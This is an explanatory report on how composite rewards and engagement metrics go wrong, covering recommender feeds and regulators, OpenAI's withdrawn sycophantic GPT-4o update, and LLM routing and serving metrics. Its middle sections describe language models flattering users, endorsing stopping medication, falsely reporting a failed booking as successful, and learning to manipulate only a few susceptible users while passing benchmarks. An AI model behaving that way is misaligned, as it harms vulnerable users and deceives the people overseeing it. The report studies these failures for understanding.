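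Engagement here means that a user picks either of the two items the platform suggests. When both items are popular, a user picks one 84.5% of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the rate for a typical user drops to 75.5%. When fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never suggesting niche items, so it never learns which users are fans.

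The alternative is to start with one item of each type and watch what the user picks. Fans almost always choose the niche item. When someone doesn't, the platform switches to popular items, usually after a single visit. The cost depends on how much the platform cares about later visits:

| Value of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in user benefit |
|---|---|---|
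| 0% | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 99.9% | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform gives up almost nothing. But the 53% gain is an average, and nearly all of it goes to very few users. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that user in the model, compared with a benefit of about 1.9 from an ordinary visit. The other 999 users each lose a little on their first visits. The conflict also arises because fans are rare. If one user in a hundred were a fan and each visit were valued at 99% of the one before, the early suggestions would raise engagement too, because fans would pick something on almost every visit.

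YouTube reports a case in which the two goals went together. When it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the figure does come from a comparison with what happened without the limits.

The model explains how a platform that optimises for engagement can fail to discover what people would love. Its users always choose what is best for them at that moment, including leaving, so it can't represent someone who watches more than they want to, or show that engagement is harmless. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences and boredom from repetition to future work. The model also treats engagement as a yes-or-no choice, so a five-minute session counts the same as a three-hour one.

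### Habit looks like satisfaction

People may open an app every day because it is worth their time or because they find it hard to stop, and both count as success on a retention measure. A ranking that makes the app harder to stop using will therefore score well, just as the agent in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world scored well by never moving on to its goal.

Regulators have begun to treat some of the behaviour that these feeds reward as a warning sign. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use when it assessed risks. These signs included how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A company that chooses weights by how many people return the next day is rewarding something close to frequent opening.

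Separately from its ranking system, TikTok sets a default 60-minute limit for users aged 13 to 17 and interrupts their feed after 10 p.m. with a guided meditation, according to RTÉ. The Commission considers its time-management tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok's side also argues that more screen time is only weakly linked to encountering harmful content. Even if that is right, it doesn't address lost sleep, which depends on how long users watch, whatever the videos contain.

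### Regulators turn to viewing time

In November 2026, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok's ranking system recommends more of a type of content the more users interact with it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

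*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports what officials said was the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that one such video may do no harm while hundreds in a row do. If so, a formula that scores each video separately will miss the problem, however well it measures satisfaction with a single video.

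The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies work poorly, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok told Chan that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are preliminary, and the company can challenge the evidence before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

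Ranking by stated preferences would help people who know what they want to avoid and say so. It would help someone less if they are unhappy and ask for more videos about unhappiness. In the X experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile posts, but it also risked reinforcing echo chambers because users saw fewer posts from the other political side.

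An American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March 2026, according to Negreiro and Anaç's *Addictive design on online platforms* (2026). In June a California judge refused to overturn a verdict that the two companies had harmed a young woman's health, MediaPost reports in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that thousands of other cases can go ahead. Addictive design can include autoplay and notifications as well as ranking, so liability for it doesn't establish that a target for time spent caused the harm.

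The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Its effect will depend largely on how regulators interpret "solely", because a platform could add a survey term with a weight so small that it rarely changes the order of the videos.

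## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and rewards for user approval

ChatGPT users can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the composite reward it used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with people when they are wrong.

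### The update and its withdrawal

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
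| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI can change it without retraining the model, so changing it was a quick partial fix.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

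### How a new term dilutes the old ones

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals: whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. It hasn't published the weights or said which signal is the one it calls the "primary reward signal".

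The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But adding a term to a reward can weaken the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same.

In this invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer.

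| Signal | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 1 | 0.80, worth 0.80 | 0.60, worth 0.60 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.70, worth 0.35 | 0.80, worth 0.40 |
| **Old total** | | **1.15** | **1.00** |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.5 | 50%, worth 0.25 | 90%, worth 0.45 |
| **New total** | | **1.40** | **1.45** |

The primary signal still favours the candid answer by 0.20 and still has a weight of 1, but its share of the total weight has dropped from two thirds to a half, and training now favours flattery. To make training favour the candid answer again, the engineers would have to raise the primary weight above 1.25 or cut the new weight below 0.375.

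A term's share of the weight is only a rough guide to its influence. If both answers had the same chance of a thumbs-up, the new term would add the same amount to each, and the candid answer would keep its lead of 0.15. Dilution changes the outcome only when the new signal scores a different answer higher by enough to close the gap.

On other questions the new term would help. Suppose two programming answers are equally clear, but the code in one doesn't run. The primary signal doesn't detect the bug and rates the broken answer 0.75 and the working one 0.70. If their chances of a thumbs-up are 20% and 80%, adding the votes changes a 0.05 lead for the broken answer into a 0.25 lead for the working one. An engineer who tested the new term on programming questions would want to keep it.

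Changes that look harmless separately can also favour flattery when combined. If each of three changes moved the comparison 0.06 towards the flattering answer, any two would leave the candid answer ahead by 0.03, but all three would put it behind by 0.03. OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately before combining them and evaluating the combined model, but only a test that measures flattery would reveal this problem.

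### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI states that the update added the votes as a reward signal, that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. It is less certain about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and included fresher data. The company's "early assessment" was that these changes and the new reward signal had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic.

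OpenAI also said it believed the changes had together weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This explanation could be tested by training two otherwise identical models, one with the votes in its reward and one without. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The arithmetic shows that dilution can happen, and it is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o's behaviour, but the published evidence doesn't establish how much of the flattery it caused.

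OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to shape its models, whereas the longer account presents the votes as an additional reward signal in this update. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes differently, but neither explains the difference.

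The system prompt may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI changed the prompt but then replaced the model too, and it later wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes to its training do.

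Georgetown Law's summary that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics" goes further than the company's account. Adding a term for votes gives user approval more total influence, but OpenAI never said it had raised an existing weight.

### Why the review let it through

OpenAI checked new models in four main ways, each with a limitation that meant it could miss the problem. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users, rather than flattery of ordinary users who asked for an honest opinion.

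The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares groups that receive different versions. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, it was likely to get good votes whether its answers had improved or just become more pleasing. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it used its interaction score both to rank posts and to decide which fixes to launch.

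The remaining check was hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements looked good. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

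OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse than an understandable reluctance to block a release over a vague feeling. The Model Spec explicitly prohibited sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, but hadn't made any of that research part of the launch process.

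### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Companies had experimented with rewarding chatbots for users' reactions well before this update. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The models were small and are long out of date, but the experiments involved real customers.

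Chai's chatbot was a model with 6 billion parameters, in a version trained on novels. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, a second model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The app used the scores only to choose replies, so the chatbot didn't change.

The scoring model learned from records of earlier conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. The researchers assigned new users to a chatbot with one of these versions or to one with no scoring model, and measured retention after 30 days.

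| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues regard retention as what companies ultimately want to raise, and conversation length as a quicker proxy for it. The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the first two rows looks real, but the difference between the last two may be chance. The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have stayed without a scoring model, a 30.3% improvement means that 13% stayed.

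One obvious flaw in the first version's labels is that they count the last reply in every conversation as a failure, because the user didn't continue. If someone writes that they are going to bed and the chatbot wishes them good night, the scoring model learns that this was a bad reply. A question that kept them up for another ten minutes would count as a good one. Like session length in video feeds, this measure doesn't reward ending at a good point.

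Conversation length also depends on more than the quality of the replies. Adding a one-second delay to each response shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%.

The researchers also tried star ratings, which are closer to ChatGPT's votes. Conversations grew 8.7% longer with a scoring model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two of four stars. With one that predicted whether it would get all four, the gain was 1.2%, within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so a top rating did little to distinguish one reply from another, and avoiding bad replies mattered more. This fits OpenAI's remark about thumbs-down votes and suggests that complaints may be a more useful signal than praise.

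The paper is unfinished in places, with a few results still given as "X%", but its live experiments had at least 10,000 users in each group. The app gained users who stayed longer, but the experiments didn't measure users' well-being, the accuracy of the replies or any harm.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when users' votes are the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated answers and away from the lowest-rated ones.

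The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one. The model learned to encourage simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with extreme political opinions. When users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as starting to smoke, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

In the fourth kind, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

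In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in the conversations about personal problems and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful plans when talking to the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

An invented example with 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible, shows why this raises the reward:

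| Policy | Approval from 980 other users | Approval from 20 susceptible users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 60% | 30% | 59.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

Encouraging only the 20 susceptible users gives the highest average, while encouraging everyone would be a bad strategy. A company that watched the average would see it rise by 1.2 percentage points. If it read 100 random conversations, it would expect two to involve susceptible users, with a 13% chance of finding none.

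Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also did little to reveal the problem, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. The model had learned to behave harmfully when it saw signs of a particular type of user, and the benchmarks contained no such signs. In the main experiment the signs were fairly blatant, because the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But targeting also emerged when the researchers removed that information.

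They tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking conversations, though, this stopped the model from lying about the booking but taught it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

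The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers admit that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, particularly in conversations with undecided users, who always had a good experience after making the harmful choice. Their model's reward also lacked an equivalent of the primary signal that OpenAI credits with restraining GPT-4o. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to target a small group, but not how often commercial training would produce this.

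Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming answers. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual evaluator who will judge its answer. With a user, it can draw on the conversation and possibly a memory of earlier ones.

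### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to how it launches models:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.
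- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside to verify them.

A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next main model, gave more detail. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and two GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

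These are large improvements, and the figures from real traffic are more convincing because they don't depend on a fixed set of prompts. But OpenAI had turned its measure of sycophancy into a target, and the card doesn't specify whether the same scoring method produced both the reward and the test results. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the method recognises.

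Suppose the engineers in the earlier business-plan example add a flattery score with a weight of −0.5, and the candid answer scores 0.1 and the flattering one 0.7. The candid answer's total becomes 1.35 and the flattering one's 1.10, so the candid answer ranks first again. But if the model finds a subtler way to flatter that users like just as much and that scores only 0.1, the flattering answer's total is 1.40, which is higher than the candid answer's. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when they filtered out lies about bookings.

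OpenAI's later safety reports focus more on emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for this and for conversations with users who show signs of mental illness, and by November both were part of its standard checks before a launch. These tests overlap with tests for sycophancy but don't replace them, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on ChatGPT's new default models that August, has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers can't tell from these reports how the figures have changed since GPT-5.

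OpenAI can also now examine a model's behaviour on realistic conversations before release. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and used software to label the results, so that it could estimate how often the model would deceive users or break content rules. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes badly biased. Unlike the A/B test of April 2025, however, the method examines what the model does rather than how much users like it.

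The August 2026 launch tested the promise to block models whose behaviour gets worse. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, triple the 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in trials with real users and would investigate the discrepancy.

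This decision was based on better evidence than the one in April 2025, because the trial measured harmful responses directly instead of counting votes. The simulated conversations were also much harder than typical use. But dangerous conversations are rare, so a trial can easily include too few of them to reveal a change. A month later, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the new model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

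## Language model routers and servers that trade quality for cost and speed

Many companies that run several language models use a router, a program that chooses which model answers each request by weighing each model's expected quality against its price and speed. A user whose request goes to a weaker model may get a worse answer without knowing that a better one was available.

### How a router learns from a reward

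A router has to choose a model before any has written an answer, so it relies on predictions. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that turns each request into 424 numbers. Forty record features such as length and formatting, and the other 384 are an embedding, a numerical summary of the request's meaning. For each available model, a linear formula uses these numbers to predict the reward for choosing it, and the router picks the model with the highest prediction.

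With the default weights, the reward is

r = g − 0.4c − 0.3ℓ − p

where g is the quality of the answer, c is the price of the call and ℓ is the latency, or time taken, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The penalty p is 0.5 if the model's provider turns the request away for exceeding a rate limit, and 0.3 if the output has the wrong format.

In live use, the router receives a reward only for the model it chose. If it sends a request to a weak model and gets a mediocre answer, it has no data on whether a strong model would have done better. Bao and colleagues reduce this problem by running a set of prompts through every model before launch. Operators can then freeze the router or let it keep learning with a bonus for models whose rewards are still uncertain.

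### Exchange rates between quality, cost and delay

This invented example compares two models for one request:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.90, worth 0.90 | 0.60, worth 0.60 |
| Cost | 0.8, worth −0.32 | 0.1, worth −0.04 |
| Latency | 0.6, worth −0.18 | 0.2, worth −0.06 |
| **Reward** | **0.40** | **0.50** |

The router sends the request to the weak model. If quality here means the chance of a correct answer, this choice produces 300 extra wrong answers in every 1,000 requests like this one. The router would choose the strong model only if the quality weight were above 1.33 or the weak model's quality were below 0.50. It uses the same weights for limericks and drug doses, though the trade-off may be good for the former and terrible for the latter.

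A router can waste money on an easy request or give a bad answer to a hard one. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) criticises most routing methods for combining these errors into one score. For example, if both models would score 0.90 for quality on an easy request, sending it to the strong model could lower the reward from 0.80 to 0.40. On a hard request where the weak model's quality is only 0.40, choosing it could lower the reward from 0.40 to 0.30, so the wasted money is penalised four times as heavily as the poor answer.

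Prices also change. If the strong model's cost in the first example halved, its reward would rise to 0.56, and it would have the highest reward. OrcaRouter can adjust to the new price if it keeps learning, but many routers send a request to the strong model when the request's predicted difficulty passes a fixed cutoff. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), operators must reset that cutoff whenever the price gap changes, even if the models' quality stays the same.

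OrcaRouter also clips cost and latency, so neither can count as more than 1. Suppose the operator sets the cap at 1 cent per call. A 5-cent call then has the same penalty as a 1-cent call, so the router would pay five times as much for a quality gain of 0.01. With a latency cap of ten seconds, an answer that takes a minute gets the same penalty as one that takes ten seconds. Clipping stops a few extreme calls from dominating what the router learns, and a cap well above normal prices does little harm, but raising the cap makes each cent below it count for less. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) caps cost in the same way but lets the user set the weights for quality and cost. The formula permits overspending beyond a cap, but Bao and colleagues report no case of it.

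Higher quality can also offset the failure penalties. An answer with a quality of 0.9 in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.6 before deductions for cost and delay, the same as a correctly formatted answer with a quality of 0.6. If another program has to read the output, the badly formatted answer is useless, but the reward reflects this only if the quality score does.

### What OrcaRouter's tests covered

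Bao and colleagues tested OrcaRouter on RouterArena, a public benchmark of 8,400 questions, with ten models to choose from. DeepSeek-chat alone answered 70.27% of questions correctly at $0.10 per 1,000 questions, while OrcaRouter answered 75.54% correctly at $1.00. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about 1.7 cents, which most businesses would pay. The benchmark's score, which combines accuracy with the logarithm of cost, rose only from 70.31 to 72.08. OrcaRouter ranked second in May 2026, but a perfect choice of model for every question would have scored 80.72.

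The preparation before launch mattered a great deal. Four versions that skipped it and saw only the rewards of the models they chose scored between 69.8 and 70.7, little or no better than always using DeepSeek-chat. A version collapsed to sending every request to DeepSeek-chat, but the researchers had deliberately given it no information about the requests.

In their experiments, Bao and colleagues set the formula's latency and failure terms to zero unless they had measured them, so the results mainly concern the trade-off between quality and cost. They offer little evidence that 0.3 is a sensible weight for latency or that the failure penalties are large enough.

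The reward also has no term for consistency. When the researchers reworded the questions, the router switched models 16.7% of the time. They then had the router use the model with the better average record whenever the top two were nearly tied. This cut the switching rate to 2.4% but lowered the benchmark score by 0.86 points.

Safety is another objective that routers can omit. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found that several routers sent easy programming and maths questions to the strong model but sent most of a small set of harmful requests to a weaker model that was easier to misuse.

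### When another model judges quality

A benchmark has an answer key, but a live router has to get its quality score from somewhere else, such as user feedback or a language model acting as a judge. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, checked a judge against the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers many academic subjects and MedQA covers medicine. The table shows how often the smallest and largest of four Gemma 4 models were right:

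| Test and source of the marks | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the judge marked down correct answers that were terse or cut off by a length limit. On MedQA, it often gave larger models full marks for confident medical prose that ended in the wrong choice.

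Either error could lead a router that uses a formula like OrcaRouter's to choose the wrong model, even while it correctly maximises its reward. Suppose the largest model's extra cost and delay reduce its reward by 0.20. On MMLU, the router would choose the smallest model because the judge's gap is 0.159, although the real gap of 0.289 justifies the largest. On MedQA, with a penalty of 0.45, the router would choose the largest model because the judge's gap is 0.507, although the real gap of 0.404 justifies the smallest.

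Part of the error on MMLU came from the length limit, which 65% of the answers hit. The answer-key figures leave out replies without a readable choice. Counting those replies as wrong would widen the real gap on MMLU to about 31 points, so leaving them out doesn't explain the judge's low estimate.

Garg and Sagtani then trained routers on the judge's marks for 12,000 everyday instructions, and the standard versions sent every request to the smallest model. The judge's marks made that model the right choice in 79.3% of the training examples, so a router could be right that often without reading the request. The routers also collapsed to the smallest model when the researchers replaced the information about each request with random numbers. This suggests that the lopsided training examples were the direct cause, and that the judge's mistakes at most contributed to the lopsidedness. Garg and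 Sagtani estimate that such a collapse lowers performance on knowledge questions by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Some judges only compare two answers. According to LiteLLM, which makes routing software, such a judge can prefer one answer even when both are poor. LiteLLM therefore also offers grades from 1 to 5, but describes them as estimates that are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Limits instead of weights

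An operator can set a budget instead of assigning a dollar value to quality. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a router that maximises quality while keeping the average cost per request below a ceiling, such as half a cent. The router should spend less than the ceiling when cheaper models do equally well. But according to the 2026 survey, as their budgets rise, many routers increasingly choose the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would be good enough.

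The operator can instead look for the cheapest router that meets fixed standards. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, using routers that may decline to answer. They capped the error rate on the requests a router answered and set a minimum share of requests it had to answer. They picked a router using one sample of requests, then checked it on new ones.

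| Rule for choosing a router | Found a router to deploy | Deployed routers that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that meets both limits | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| At least 5 points inside both limits | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| At least 10 points inside both limits | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| At least 5 points inside, after allowing for sampling error | 85.79% | 0.73% |

The cheapest routers tend to be close to the limits, because they save money by using weaker models or answering fewer requests. Choosing among many routers also favours those that happened to do well in the sample, which is regressional Goodhart again. The average breach was 3.15 percentage points, so not all the failures were trivial. More of them came from answering too few requests than from making too many errors.

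A safety margin prevents most of these failures, but it requires a more expensive router, and sometimes no router meets it. The results come from recorded answers to benchmark questions, and 12 of the 19 task groups are parts of MMLU. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to a company's own traffic, though the reason for leaving a margin still applies.

### Service targets and goodput

After a router chooses a model, the server has to run it fast enough. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers mainly track the time to first token, which is how long the user waits before any text appears, and the time per output token, which is the average time for each later token. They may also limit the gap between consecutive tokens.

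Service targets usually apply to the slowest requests because averages hide the worst delays. A "P99" target of two seconds means that 99% of requests must take two seconds or less. Goodput is the amount of work a server completes per second within its targets. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) uses goodput because ordinary throughput counts all completed work, no matter how slow the requests were.

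The way engineers test a server can make these figures look too good. According to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a common mistake is to have each simulated user wait for a reply before sending the next request. With ten such users, a server that replies in one second receives ten requests per second. If it slows down to five seconds, it receives only two per second, so the load drops when the server is overloaded, whereas real customers would keep arriving. The first few minutes of a test can also make the server look better than it is, because its memory hasn't filled up yet.

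### Better scores for no better service

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving* that a server can improve its score by delivering text later. Suppose a target allows at most 0.2 seconds between tokens. A server sends the first token after half a second and another every 0.05 seconds, but pauses for one second after the twentieth to start on someone else's request. The server misses the target, but a person reading ten tokens per second wouldn't notice the pause, because they would still be on the twentieth token when the next one arrived.

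The server can meet the target by holding tokens back and releasing one every 0.1 seconds. Someone reading at a steady pace gains nothing, and someone who skims gets the twentieth token almost a second later than before.

Wang and colleagues tested this trick with vLLM, a widely used serving program. It made the gaps between tokens almost constant and left throughput unchanged, but didn't reduce the time users spent waiting for something to read. They argue that a popular scheduling technique, which splits the processing of long prompts into chunks, gets much of its apparent benefit in a similar way, because users wouldn't have noticed many of the pauses it removes. The study demonstrates the flaw in the measure, but it doesn't show any company delaying text to exploit it.

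They also object that goodput doesn't count late work, so a server can raise it by abandoning requests that have missed their target. In an invented example, a server handles one request at a time, each request takes two seconds, and the target is to finish within five seconds of arrival. Requests A, B and C arrive together, and D arrives two seconds later.

| Plan | On time | Late | Never answered | Benefit under a new measure |
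|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in order of arrival | A, B | C and D, by 1 second each | none | 390 |
| Drop C | A, B, D | none | C | 300 |
| Answer D before C | A, B, D | C, by 3 seconds | none | 385 |

Under goodput, the first plan has two successes and each of the others has three. Dropping C therefore scores higher than making two people wait one extra second, and the same as answering C late. If new requests kept arriving, a server tuned for goodput would never improve its score by returning to C. Wang and colleagues derived this from the formula and didn't measure it on a running system.

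The last column uses a version of their replacement, "smooth goodput". The benefit of a request is the number of tokens the user receives minus a penalty for waiting:

benefit = n − α × f(l)

Here n is the number of tokens and l is how long the user is left with nothing to read. Wang and colleagues give each token a deadline based on reading speed, and l is the largest delay past any deadline. Holding tokens back can't improve this measure. The function f and the weight α determine how much waiting matters. The table assumes 100 tokens per answer, a penalty of 5 per second and a single deadline for the whole answer.

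Smooth goodput fixes the example but is still a composite with an exchange rate between its goals. With these numbers, an answer more than 20 seconds late has negative benefit. The formula has no penalty for a request that gets no tokens, so dropping the late request would again improve the score. A separate penalty for unanswered requests would remove this incentive. The measure also gives more credit to longer answers. On programming tasks, Garg and Sagtani's smallest model wrote 50–65% more tokens than the largest, and smooth goodput would count the extra tokens as added benefit even if they were useless.

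### Rewards for autoscaling

Autoscaling software adjusts the number of running machines as demand changes. More machines reduce delays but cost more, so researchers often train these systems with a composite reward.

The reward in *Learning to Remember* (2026), a study of small servers placed close to users, is a weighted sum of four scores. Meeting the latency target has a weight of 0.55, and the other three scores cover processor efficiency, the share of successful requests and stability. The latency score is highest up to 20 milliseconds, falls steadily after that and becomes a sharp penalty beyond 50. Varying the latency weight changed the average reward by 0.449, compared with 0.120 for the weight on successful requests. These figures measure changes in the reward, not how many more requests fail.

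A failure rate depends on which requests it includes. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 100 time out, a failure rate of 10%. If the server instead rejects 300 requests and fails on 7 of the remaining 700, a monitor that counts only accepted requests reports 1%, although 307 requests went unanswered. *Learning to Remember* avoids this by measuring from the sender's side, where a request fails if it returns an error or takes more than 20 seconds. For a chatbot, even this measure would count a confident wrong answer as a success, because the server delivered it without an error.

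*SAIR* (2026) uses a reward that combines latency, cost and missed targets with a bonus for acting early. The extra terms address a problem that the paper attributes to threshold-based rewards, under which systems added machines only after missing a target, then swung between too many and too few. A threshold reward is the same whether a server is well within its target or about to miss it. The new reward's weights put latency ahead of cost, and performance got worse when the researchers made the weights equal or favoured cost.

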